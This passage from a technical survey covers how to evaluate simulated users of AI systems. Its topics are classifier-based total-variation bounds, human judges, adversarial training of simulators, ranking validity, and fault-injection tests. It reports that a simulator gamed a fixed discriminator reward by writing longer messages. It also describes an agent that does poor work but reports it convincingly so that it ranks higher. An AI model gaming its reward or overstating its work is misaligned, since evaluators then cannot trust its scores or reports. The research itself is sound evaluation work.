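Accuracy has a direct connection to total variation, the share of simulated users who would have to change their behavior for the two groups to match. Let $A$ be the set of sessions that the classifier labels as real. Write $P(A)$ for the share of real sessions in that set and $Q(A)$ for the share of simulated ones. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is

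$$\tfrac12P(A)+\tfrac12\bigl(1-Q(A)\bigr)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\bigl(P(A)-Q(A)\bigr).$$

The best possible classifier puts a session in $A$ whenever it is more common among real users than among simulated ones. $P(A)-Q(A)$ is then the sum of all the positive differences between the groups. The positive and negative differences cancel out overall, so this sum is half the total of the absolute differences, which is the total variation. Therefore

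$$\text{best accuracy}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),\qquad \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\ge 2\times\text{accuracy}-1.$$

In the online shop with its three types of customer, the total variation was 0.30, so no classifier that sees only these types can exceed 65% accuracy. The best rule labels customers who ask one question as simulated and everyone else as real. It is right for 50% of real customers and 80% of simulated ones, which averages 65%.

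A real classifier may be worse than the best possible one, so its accuracy on test sessions gives only a lower bound on the total variation distance between real and simulated sessions, and that bound has a margin of error. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier for each of 24 simulators, using 5,000 real conversations and 5,000 simulated ones, with a fifth of them held out for testing. Accuracy ranged from 90.92% to 99.63%, so the estimated lower bound was 0.82 for the simulator that was hardest to detect and 0.99 for the easiest.

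These accuracies also confirm that the study's clustering hid some of the difference. When the two groups are the same size, the JS divergence equals the average information a conversation provides about its label. An error rate of 9.08% requires a divergence of at least 0.39 nats, but the best simulator scored 0.246 on coding after clustering.

The classifier received only the embedded descriptions of behavior, not the conversations. The bound still holds, because describing both groups in the same way can hide differences between them but cannot create any.

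### Why chance accuracy proves little

An accuracy near 50% can mean that the simulator is good or that the classifier is bad. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *ConvApparel*. They collected 4,146 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI recommender that was either helpful or deliberately poor. They also generated 3,549 conversations with three simulators built on Google's Gemini models. One simulator followed a written prompt, a second also received three similar human conversations as examples at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the human conversations.

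The discriminator, a small Gemini model, reached an accuracy of 0.99 after training on the full dataset. With instructions but no training, it had scored only 0.57 on the same simulators. Labeling every conversation as human would have scored about 0.54, so the untrained result alone would suggest near-perfect simulation.

The groups in this experiment were slightly unequal in size, so the simple bound needs a small correction. Total variation is at least one minus the error rate on real sessions minus the error rate on simulated ones. Even if all the errors fell on the smaller group, an accuracy of 0.99 would imply a total variation of at least about 0.98. With very unequal groups, a classifier can reach high accuracy by giving nearly everything the more common label. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) suggests correcting for this by changing the cutoff between the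 two labels.

Even the best possible classifier can miss a simulator's errors on a small group of users. If a simulator got the 2% of users who are open to manipulation completely wrong and everyone else exactly right, the total variation would be 0.02 and the best possible accuracy 51%. A researcher would need about 15,500 test sessions for an 80% chance of detecting this, so a passing result on a few hundred sessions would be almost no evidence that the simulator gets those users right.

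### Does the classifier detect style or decisions?

High classifier accuracy shows that simulated and real sessions differ, but the difference may be trivial. For example, if every simulated customer ended each message with a period and no real customer did, a classifier could reach 100% accuracy even if both groups bought the same products.

*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains what an ideal classifier's output measures. If it gives a session probability $c$ of being real, the odds $c/(1-c)$ equal the likelihood ratio, up to a known constant that is one for balanced groups. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the session is among real users than among simulated ones. A session's probability is a product of user and system factors, and if both groups used the same system, the system factors cancel out:

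$$\frac{c}{1-c}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P(u_t\mid h_t)}{\hat P(u_t\mid h_t)}.$$

Here $P$ is the real user response function and $\hat P$ is the simulator's. Each user action $u_t$ combines a decision, such as rejecting a jacket, with the words that express it. A large difference in wording can therefore dominate the ratio and make it almost impossible to tell from the ratio whether the decisions match.

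If the two groups used different systems, the system factors do not cancel, and the classifier can tell the groups apart without learning anything about users. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), by Gul, Laban and colleagues, the real users had talked to ChatGPT and the simulated users to a Qwen model. The classifier separated the two groups perfectly when it could read the assistant's messages, so Gul, Laban and colleagues gave it only the users' messages. The same mismatch may have raised the accuracies that Mehri and colleagues found, because users react to what an assistant writes.

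In the clothes-shopping data, much of the difference was in the words. Meshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the single words and pairs of adjacent words in each conversation, and it reached 0.92. This suggests that style accounts for much of the difference, but wording can also reflect a user's decisions, since "too expensive" is both a choice of words and a reason for rejecting a product. A cleaner check would be to train a classifier only on those decisions: what the user accepted, what they rejected and when they left.

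Meshi and colleagues also trained discriminators on one simulator and tested them on another. Each was perfect on the simulator it had trained on. A discriminator trained on the fine-tuned simulator also recognized 96.4% of the prompted simulator's conversations, but one trained on the prompted simulator recognized only 4.1% of the fine-tuned simulator's. The prompted simulator evidently had obvious flaws that fine-tuning removed, but the fine-tuned one had subtler flaws that a discriminator could learn only from examples.

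This asymmetry makes it hard to treat a discriminator's output as a general measure of realism. Meshi and colleagues call the probability that a conversation is human its human-likeness score. The fine-tuned simulator averaged 0.963 with a discriminator trained on the prompted simulator, and 0.000 with one trained on the fine-tuned simulator itself. A discriminator trained on all three simulators gave their conversations an average of 0.004, so its score could not rank them either. Yet the two simulators that used human conversations were closer to people than the prompted one on most of the study's behavioral statistics. Those statistics are more useful than the classifier for comparing simulators that are all easy to detect.

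### Checking for differences in the records

Some differences come from how the sessions were recorded. A real log might lack reading times for some pages, while a simulator fills in every field. Zerhoudi (2026), in *SIMEVAL-IR*, a toolkit for evaluating simulated searchers, requires four extra tests alongside the main classifier to catch problems like this:

- A metadata-only classifier sees which fields are present in each session but none of their values. If it succeeds, the main classifier may have learned the file format instead of the behavior.
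- A structure-only classifier sees statistics about the sequence of actions, such as how often a click follows a query. Its score indicates how much of the difference lies in the structure of the session.
- A masked classifier works without the features that measure session length. If accuracy falls sharply, the main classifier was relying mostly on length.
- A classifier trained on shuffled labels has nothing to learn, so it should perform at chance. If it does better, there is probably an error in the test itself.

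Zerhoudi measures performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random real session as more likely to be real than a random simulated one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The toolkit discards the main result unless the metadata-only and shuffled-label classifiers both stay below about 0.55. This rule is sensible but incomplete. For example, a simulator might round its timestamps to whole seconds while the log does not. A classifier that uses timestamps could exploit that difference, but a test of which fields are present would miss it.

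Zerhoudi's experiment comes closer to isolating decisions than the clothes-shopping experiment. Four simulators received the same result pages as real searchers, and their clicks replaced the searchers' clicks. The classifier used the sequence of actions but not the text. Against a click model based on the position of each result, its AUC was 0.577 on 1,257 sessions from a research collection, which is close to chance, and 0.910 against the same type of model on 2,000 sessions from AOL's search log. Zerhoudi attributes the first result to short sessions that fit the model's assumptions, and notes that AOL's longer sessions give the classifier more evidence. The same type of simulator can therefore be hard to detect in one log and easy to detect in another. Zerhoudi also found that the classifier's score hardly predicted whether a simulator ranked search systems correctly.

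### Human judges

People can also do the classifier's job. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of programmers who work with AI coding agents. It is based on recorded sessions, and its instructions include what the original programmer wanted and when they tended to intervene. Four annotators saw pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and chose the one they thought was real. In 312 judgments on 156 pairs, they chose the simulated session 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%).

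Wu and colleagues conclude from the interval's inclusion of 50% that people generally can't tell the two kinds of session apart, but the interval is too wide to support this. It also includes 41%, which would mean that annotators identified the real user 59% of the time. The data are therefore consistent with both chance performance and a moderate ability to spot the simulator. Even if judges split exactly evenly, it would take nearly 400 independent judgments for the whole interval to fall between 45% and 55%.

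The reported interval is probably too narrow. It matches what the standard formula gives for 312 independent judgments, but these judgments were not independent. Each pair received two judgments, the 156 pairs came from only 52 tasks, and some annotators may be consistently better than others.

Accuracy in paired tests is also not directly comparable with the accuracy of a classifier that sees one session at a time. A judge who sees a real and a simulated session together can compare them, so the same difference between the groups allows higher accuracy. In the shop example, seeing one real and one simulated customer together raises the best possible accuracy from 65% to 67%. For paired judgments, total variation is at least the accuracy minus one half, a weaker bound than the same accuracy would give for single sessions.

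People can also be wrong more often than chance. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed participants a user's past messages and two possible replies, one real and one simulated. The study recruited 360 people, and those who judged the best chat simulator chose its reply as the real one 57% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points. This is evidence of a detectable difference, because a judge who always made the opposite choice would have been right 57% of the time. The simulated replies matched people's idea of a human reply better than the real replies did. On Reddit discussions, the corresponding figure was 50%, again with a margin of about 5 points.

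### Training a simulator against a discriminator

If a discriminator can identify unrealistic sessions, developers can use its output to improve the simulator. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which two models train in turn. A discriminator learns to separate a generator's examples from real ones, and the generator then learns to produce examples that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real.

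An early version for recommenders applied this method mostly to the system's side of the session. *Simulating User Feedback for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendations* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2019) used 272,250 recorded sessions from an online shop. Its generator takes in what a shopper has seen and done, then picks the next product as the shop's existing recommender would. The discriminator classifies a product as logged or generated, and also predicts whether the shopper will skip, click or buy. Only this prediction simulates the user. The adversarial training rewards choices that resemble the existing recommender's, so the discriminator could classify a product that only a new recommender would show as fake, however well it predicted the shopper's response.

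In *DIAL* (2025), Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues applied the method to the user's side, with a simulator of people who use Ash, a mental health support chatbot. They first fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on as many as 160,000 real sessions. This made the simulator repetitive, because it learned common phrases at the expense of rare ones. They then used a smaller Llama model as a discriminator. It reads a conversation and, after each user message, estimates the probability $p_t$ that the user is real. Each message receives the reward

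$$r_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-\log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}},$$

which is positive if the message made the user seem more real. If the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.5, for example, the reward is about −1.39.

For the two messages with the lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives. The researchers pair better messages with worse ones, keeping only pairs in which the better message has a positive reward and the worse one a negative reward. They use direct preference optimization to train the simulator to prefer the better message in each pair. Then they train a new discriminator on sessions from the updated simulator and repeat the process, for three rounds in total.

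Zhu and colleagues measured progress by training a discriminator on 1,600 sessions for each version of the simulator and testing it on 400. The table shows the correlation between its labels and the correct ones, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last column shows how often human judges identified the real session in a pair.

| Simulator | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
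| Fine-tuned only | 24.3 | 64.7 | 80.1 | 67% |
| After round 1 | 5.5 | 40.6 | 58.3 | 64% |
| After round 2 | 8.2 | 34.7 | 51.3 | 56% |
| After round 3 | 5.5 | 28.0 | 33.9 | 55% |

Training clearly made the simulator harder to detect, but even in the last round the discriminator did much better after ten turns than after one. Small differences in individual messages add up, so a simulator can write a nearly perfect first message and still produce unrealistic sessions. The correlations also depend on the quality of the discriminators, and one trained on more than 1,600 sessions might find more differences.

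The human results are less certain. Four members of the research team each judged 25 pairs per simulator and learned the correct answer after each pair, which made them better trained than most judges. All four mistook the final simulator for a real user more often than they did the original. But with 100 judgments per simulator, the margin of error on the final simulator's 55% is about 10 points.

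Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot's problem rates with simulated users tracked those with real users, which the discriminator did not reward. They ran 14 versions of the chatbot with simulated users and counted problems such as repeated questions or unempathetic replies. The correlation with problem rates among real users was 0.528 before adversarial training, 0.818 after the second round and 0.781 after the third. This is encouraging, but with 14 chatbots the margins of error overlap heavily. GPT-5 identified the problems, and a human annotator agreed with fewer than half of those it flagged.

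### Why the test needs a fresh discriminator

Once a discriminator's score has served as a reward, a high score is no longer good evidence of realism, because training raises the score in whatever way is easiest. Gul and colleagues found that their simulator learned to get nearly the maximum reward from a fixed discriminator within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and holding shorter conversations. They therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations and a sample of older ones.

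They evaluated each version of the simulator with three other discriminators. One was trained on conversations from that version alone, another was trained on conversations from many simulators, and the third was Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. A conversation passed if at least one of the three scored it 50 or more out of 100. The table gives average scores, and higher scores mean more human.

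| Version of the simulator | Trained on this version | Trained on many simulators | Pangram | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2% |
| No discriminator reward | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0% |
| Fixed discriminator | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.3% |
| Retrained discriminator | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8% |
| Retrained, without task rewards | 2.7 | 15.3 | 78.8 | 81.2% |

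Training against a fixed discriminator was worse than using no discriminator. Retraining the discriminator helped a great deal, and Gul and colleagues conclude that their simulator became better at its task without losing naturalness. The pass rate supports this, but passing requires only one favorable score out of three. The strictest measure was a new discriminator trained on that simulator's own conversations. Its average score for the simulator fell from 25.3 to 9.4, while real conversations averaged 96.4.

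The other rewards explain part of this fall. Gul and colleagues also rewarded the simulator for conveying everything the user wanted and for ending conversations at the right time. When they removed the discriminator reward, the score fell even further, to 6.6. But the version without the task rewards scored only 2.7, although it had the highest pass rate and by far the best Pangram score. A simulator trained against a regularly retrained discriminator can therefore still have flaws that a new discriminator easily detects.

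A fair test needs a discriminator that played no part in training the simulator, learns from the final simulator's sessions, and is tested on real users whose sessions were not used to train either model. It should preferably also be a different kind of model, since two similar ones may miss the same flaws. Wang and colleagues took some of these precautions. They had one language model compare each simulated reply with the real one on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores meant the simulated reply seemed more likely to be the human one. They used this score as the training reward and tested the simulator with a different company's model. They capped the rewarded score at 5 because, in early trials, the simulator had learned to seem more human than people. The cap is still above the midpoint of 4, so the simulator could gain by seeming slightly more human than the real user. This may be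 why people chose its chat replies 57% of the time.

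## Does a realistic simulator judge systems correctly?

Most developers use a simulator to find out which of several systems works best. They can directly test how well it does this by comparing its ranking of systems with one from a source they already trust. Search researchers call this tester-based evaluation, because the simulator is used to test systems. The method doesn't measure how closely simulated users resemble people, so researchers can compare its results with measures of realism to see whether more realistic simulators also rank systems more accurately.

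### Scoring a ranking

Suppose a researcher has five search engines, A to E, and human relevance judgments put them in alphabetical order from best to worst. She runs the simulator on each engine, computes a score from the simulated clicks, and gets the order A, C, B, D, E. Kendall's tau compares the two orders pair by pair:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

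Five engines form ten pairs, and the simulator reverses only B and C, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Identical orders score 1, opposite orders score −1, and random orders average zero. With few systems, a high score can easily occur by chance. A random order of five systems scores 0.8 or more about 4% of the time, while a random order of ten exceeds 0.5 only about 2% of the time. τ also gives every pair the same weight, whether the two systems are almost equal or far apart.

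A developer with several new systems may have no trusted ranking of them to check a simulator against. Labhishetty and Zhai's RATE method (2022) uses the consensus of several simulators instead. As Zerhoudi describes it, the method gives more weight to simulators that agree with the consensus, recomputes the consensus, and repeats until the weights settle. This works well against a simulator that ranks systems at random, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the simulators share. Shared mistakes are a real risk with language-model simulators, since Mehri and colleagues found that many of them resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

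### Why resemblance and correct rankings can come apart

Bernard and Balog treat resemblance to real users, the objective for training, as separate from accurate prediction of a system's performance, the objective for evaluation. If $M(S,U)$ is the performance of system $S$ with real users and $M(S,U^*)$ is its performance with simulated ones, the evaluation objective is

$$|M(S,U)-M(S,U^*)|\le\varepsilon,$$

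where the developer chooses the margin $\varepsilon$. Ranking validity requires less than this, because some errors cancel out. Write $b(S)=M(S,U^*)-M(S,U)$ for the simulator's error on system $S$. For two systems A and B,

$$M(B,U^*)-M(A,U^*)=\bigl[M(B,U)-M(A,U)\bigr]+\bigl[b(B)-b(A)\bigr].$$

If real users succeed 50% of the time with system A and 55% with system B, a simulator that adds 15 points to both rates still ranks B first. A simulator that adds 15 points to A and only 5 to B ranks A first, by 65% to 60%, even though its errors are smaller on average. Whether the ranking is correct therefore depends on how the simulator's errors differ between systems, and comparing the simulator with logs from only one system can't measure that difference.

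A perfectly realistic simulator would judge systems correctly. For a score between 0 and 1, such as a success rate, the error on a system can't exceed the total variation between real and simulated sessions with that system. If one system really leads another by 10 points, a simulator with a total variation below 0.05 on both must rank them correctly. But Mehri and colleagues, using classifiers they trained, estimated a total variation of at least 0.82 for all 24 of their simulators. With values that high, the bound can't guarantee a correct ranking, and the ranking depends on which differences happen to affect the score. Simulated users who say thank you too often may not affect it, but ones who never give up will inflate the score of any system that is slow to complete the task.

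Bernard and Balog's argument is stronger than their evidence for it. In their most striking case, the simulator that exactly matched the reference users' success rate came last of four on both measures of behavioral similarity. However, their formula appears to count every dialogue as a success if the user has positive values for patience and attitude. Both the simulated and reference users had positive values, so both success rates would have been 100% whatever the users did. The two similarity measures are more informative. One compares what users do immediately after each system action, and the other compares whole sequences of actions. The τ between their rankings of the simulators was never above 0.33, so there was no single answer to which simulator behaves most like real users.

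### An experiment with search engines

Zerhoudi used the SIMEVAL-IR toolkit to measure both realism and ranking validity for each of four simulators. Two are standard click models. In the first (PBM), a click depends on a result's position and relevance, and the second (DBN) also lets satisfied users stop looking. The third simulator is a simple heuristic that clicks by position alone. The fourth, LLM-sim, is a click model with habits attributed to language models, such as examining results further down the page, but it doesn't use a language model.

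Zerhoudi created ten artificial search engines to be ranked. Each orders a pool of documents by a mixture of true relevance and random noise, with less noise in the better engines. The trusted ranking uses a standard score, computed from relevance judgments, that is higher when relevant documents are near the top. The table lists each simulator's τ and the discriminator's AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

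| Simulator | AUC, research collection | τ, research collection | AUC, AOL log | τ, AOL log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBM | 0.577 | 0.778 | 0.910 | 0.822 |
| DBN | 0.768 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 1.000 |
| Position only | 0.747 | −0.067 | 0.919 | 0.067 |
| LLM-sim | 0.804 | 0.956 | 0.896 | 0.956 |

On the AOL log, the discriminator detected PBM and the position-only heuristic about equally easily. But PBM ranked 41 of the 45 pairs of engines correctly, while the heuristic ranked 24 correctly, about the number expected by chance. The heuristic clicks the same way whatever an engine puts on the page, so its clicks carry almost no information about quality. On the research collection, the simulator that was easiest to detect produced the best ranking, with only one pair reversed.

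Zerhoudi then ran each simulator with six random seeds on each dataset, which gave 48 configurations, and correlated their realism scores with their τ values. The discriminator's score had almost no correlation with ranking agreement (r = +0.09). The correlation was stronger for differences in click depth, or how far down the page users click (r = −0.43), and for the Fréchet distance between whole sessions (r = −0.40). Both are negative because simulators closer to real users on these measures tended to rank the engines better.

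The discriminator did better on AOL alone, where its correlation was +0.51. Zerhoudi doesn't explain the sign, but a higher score seems to mean a more realistic simulator, because in the table the simulators that were harder to detect on AOL tended to rank better. Zerhoudi attributes the weak overall result to the classifier learning quirks of each dataset that don't carry over to another.

The advantage of click depth may not carry over either. Its correlation was −0.75 on AOL, but no distance measure had a significant correlation on the research collection. Zerhoudi attributes this to small samples of about 200 sessions per seed. The results may also differ because they depend heavily on the heuristic, the only simulator that ranked badly. It had the largest click-depth distance of the four simulators on AOL but the second smallest on the research collection. The 48 configurations also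 come from only these four simulators, so they are not independent, and the reported significance levels are probably too optimistic.

The experiment was also an easy test of ranking. The artificial engines differ only in how much noise they contain, while real search engines differ in many ways. The three successful simulators also base their clicks on relevance, apparently using the same judgments that define the trusted order. If so, the information needed to rank the engines correctly was already built into the simulators, and the experiment only tested whether it could be recovered from noisy clicks.

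A harder test is to compare simulated rankings with the opinions of people who used the systems. Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, did this for nine conversational recommenders. A simulator built on a language model ranked them more reliably than an agenda-based one, but still had trouble reproducing the order for a diverse set of systems. Published accuracy scores, which typically count how often a target item appears among the top recommendations, also matched users' reported satisfaction poorly. A simulator could therefore reproduce the accepted ranking based on those scores and still be wrong about which recommenders people like.

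### Comparisons with people on customer-service tasks

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. This benchmark tests AI agents that handle requests about flights and online orders. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and an automatic check determines whether it succeeded, mainly by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one.

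*Lost in Simulation* first kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. On 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who tested two identical agents, one with each customer, would conclude that the agent tested with Sonnet 4.5 was about 9 points better. Using the same simulator for every agent removes this problem, though the simulator may still suit some agents more than others.

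The researchers then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 participants in most groups. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had always completed, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. With White speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time. The two averages were close because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Within the difficulty levels, the simulated and human rates differed by 11.7 points on average.

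With Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded only 39.4% of the time, and the average error rose to 20.3 points. The gap between the two groups remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the group with the lower rate had only 22 members. Among participants under 35, the average error was 18.9 points for Indians, 17.6 for Nigerians and 15.6 for Kenyans, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English.

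Some of the error within difficulty levels would have appeared even with perfect simulated users. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will still fail all five attempts about a third of the time, and the task will go into the 0% group. People who then try the task will seem to do surprisingly well. This effect can't explain the gap between dialects, because both dialect groups faced the same tasks with the same difficulty labels.

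These group differences could affect rankings as well as success rates. If one agent understands African American Vernacular English better than another, a simulator that never writes in that dialect will not reveal the advantage. The study could not measure how often group differences affect rankings, because people used only one agent, GPT-4o.

The simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. Users caused 62.2% of the failures in the human conversations, often because they misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A developer who worked only from simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's execution errors and too little on improving how it handles confused users.

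The second study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, combined realism and outcomes in one index from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts cover behavior: communication style and how customers reveal information, ask for clarification, and react to errors. The fifth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, and the sixth measures how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match its success rates with people. The score for each behavior is twice the smaller of the human and simulated rates, divided by their sum and multiplied by 100. For example, 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's contained polite words, which gives a score of 48.

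Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best of 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded with 63.6% of human customers. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, at up to 77.8%.

A simulator could do well on one part of the index and poorly on another. GPT-4o scored 31.5 on communication style, where people scored 87.4. Yet the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points across difficulty levels, close to the 8.1-point difference between two groups of people. GPT-5.1 came closest of the main simulators to matching people's reactions to errors, but the agent's success rates with it were off by 17.2 points, more than with almost any other simulator. These results support Bernard and Balog's argument better than their own experiment does, because the outcomes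 come from real conversations.

Trying to make a simulator more human could make its predictions worse. When prompted to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors, GPT-5-mini moved closer to human levels of politeness and early disclosure of details on 50 tasks. But the average error in success rates grew from 18 points to 29, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small experiment with one prompt, so a better prompt might avoid the problem.

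People's judgments of success also differed from the benchmark's. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. Either judgment can be wrong, because a customer can't see whether the agent wrote the wrong entry in the database, and the automatic check can miss an acceptable alternative solution. A developer has to decide which judgment a simulator should predict, since agents that do well by one standard may do badly by the other.

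Like *Lost in Simulation*, this study had people talk to only one agent. Together, the two studies give good evidence that simulated success rates are unreliable, but neither tested whether simulators rank agents correctly.

### Testing the tests with deliberate faults

A high score on an evaluation suite might mean very little if realism and correct judgment are hard to measure. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by deliberately adding faults to a simulator and checking which suites detected them. They started with real sessions in which people worked with AI agents to make things such as apps, games and designs. A language model wrote a profile of each user's goal, requirements and style, and a simulator then played that user with a new agent. For each session, they made a normal version and versions that each had one of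 ten faults. A suite counted as detecting a fault if at least one of its measures reliably scored the faulty version lower than the normal one.

They tested the behavioral part of the index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* and three other suites: SimulatorArena, VISTA, and measures adapted from SWE-Together, the programming benchmark by Wu and colleagues. The table shows which faults those three suites caught.

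| What the faulty simulated user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favors one chosen agent | No | No | No |
| Stays dissatisfied because the real user disliked an earlier agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approves broken or incomplete work | Yes | No | No |
| Stops too early | No | No | Yes |
| States all requirements at the start | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pursues a different goal | No | Yes | No |
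| Forgets firm requirements | No | No | Yes |
| Writes in a different style | Yes | No | Yes |
| Helps the agent debug its work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switches to another language | Yes | Yes | No |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six faults, and VISTA caught five. The Sim2Real index caught none, but that understates how well it detects them. It works only on groups of conversations, and Zhou and colleagues tested it on random samples of 100. When the writing style was changed, it scored the normal group higher in 91% of samples, but the criterion required about 97.5%.

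Nothing caught favoritism toward one agent, the kind of error most likely to spoil a ranking. This error can also arise without being planted. In one pair of ordinary sessions, a simulated user asked two agents for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. The simulated user called both results "perfect," although one agent delivered image files and the other supplied only text to paste into an image generator.

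Composite scores for all three suites in the table rose on average when the simulated users were instructed to approve broken work. The faulty user scored higher than the normal one in 66% of comparisons for SimulatorArena, 63% for VISTA and 71% for SWE-Together, counting ties as half. The SWE-Together measures treat corrections and frustration as bad signs, and a user who accepts everything rarely shows either. The fault did show up in SimulatorArena, but only in its score for writing style, which has little to do with the quality of the work.

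People were not much better at spotting the faults. When raters saw a normal and a faulty session side by side, they identified the faulty one 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half correct. They did best when the fault was switched languages (68%) or approval of broken work (66%).

### Evaluating simulators at three levels

Zhou and colleagues propose a suite that reports three scores. For the first score, a language model labels each user message as accepting, extending, correcting, redirecting or rejecting the agent's work. An agent gains a point for each acceptance and for the user's final decision to stop, and loses one for each correction or rejection. The suite ranks agents by these points, adjusted for the number of reactions, and compares the result with a reference ranking.

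The second level compares groups of users by their mix of actions, basic statistics such as message length, how their reactions change after an error, and how much of the information in the conversation comes from them. The third level checks whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, requirements and character. An overall score combines the three levels.

This suite caught all ten faults, but it had an advantage over the others because the same team designed the suite and the faults, and because having more measures gave it more chances to catch something. Its group-level scores improved when simulated users stopped too early, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real people and cutting it short made the lengths match. A requirement check at the third level caught early stopping, but it scored the normal session higher only 56% of the time. When half of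 a simulated group approved broken work, no group-level measure could distinguish that group from a normal one.

The researchers applied the suite to six simulators and 351 real sessions. The reference ranking of nine agents came from real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. The first three simulators in the table use profiles written with Zhou and colleagues' method. The fourth and fifth use published instructions, and MIMESIS-9B is a model trained to simulate users.

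| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Group behavior | Individual users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| Profile-based, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator was best at all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator ranked the nine agents most accurately, ordering 30 of the 36 pairs correctly (τ = 0.67). The Sonnet 5 simulator was closest to people in group behavior and had the best overall score, but it ordered only 26 pairs correctly (τ = 0.44). A random ranking would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

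In this small set, realistic group behavior did not predict how well a simulator ranked agents. Across the 15 possible pairs of simulators, the one with more realistic group behavior ranked agents better in seven pairs and worse in seven, with one tie. Fidelity to individual users was a somewhat better predictor, since the simulator with higher fidelity ranked agents better in ten pairs and worse in four. Six simulators are too few to generalize from, but the result fits Zerhoudi's finding that realism can be a poor guide to ranking validity.

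### Valid for what?

A claim that a simulator is valid should specify what it is valid for. Someone who wants to use a simulator to choose between agents should test how well it ranks them, because style scores and discriminator results are poor substitutes for that test. As a practical compromise, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends comparing many agents in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. If the agents rank in the same order with people, developers have direct evidence that the simulator is valid for choosing between them.

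Even if a simulator has been shown to rank one set of systems correctly, that result applies only to systems that differ in similar ways. A simulator that correctly ranks search engines by the quality of their results may misrank two agents when one does good work and the other does poor work but describes it more convincingly. If the simulated user believes whatever the agents report, the second agent will rank higher, and a test on search engines would not reveal this problem.

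## Why does matching the log leave responses to a new policy undetermined?

A simulator can reproduce a log perfectly and still be badly wrong about a policy that didn't produce it. Meshi and colleagues warn that a simulator overfitted to conversations with one system may match their statistics and seem human to a discriminator, yet fail with a modified system. Measuring the match more carefully doesn't help much, because most of the problem comes from what the log contains. The new policy may put users in situations that are missing or rare in the log. The log may leave out the reasons for the system's choices. Users may also behave differently because they believe the new system works differently.

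### Situations that are missing from the log

Suppose a news app's logging policy never shows two alarming items in a row, and researchers fit two user models to its log. In both models, a user clicks an alarming item with probability 0.3 if the previous item was calm. The models differ only when the previous item was also alarming. The probability then drops to 0.1 in the fatigue model and rises to 0.9 in the escalation model.

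Since that situation never occurs in the log, both models give the same probability to every logged session. They have the same perplexity and the same distance from the log on every feature. When they run with the logging policy, no discriminator can tell their sessions apart. Logging more sessions under that policy would not help distinguish the models.

Now the app tries a policy that shows ten alarming items in a row. The expected number of clicks is

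$$\text{fatigue: } 0.3+9\times0.1=1.2,\qquad \text{escalation: } 0.3+9\times0.9=8.4.$$

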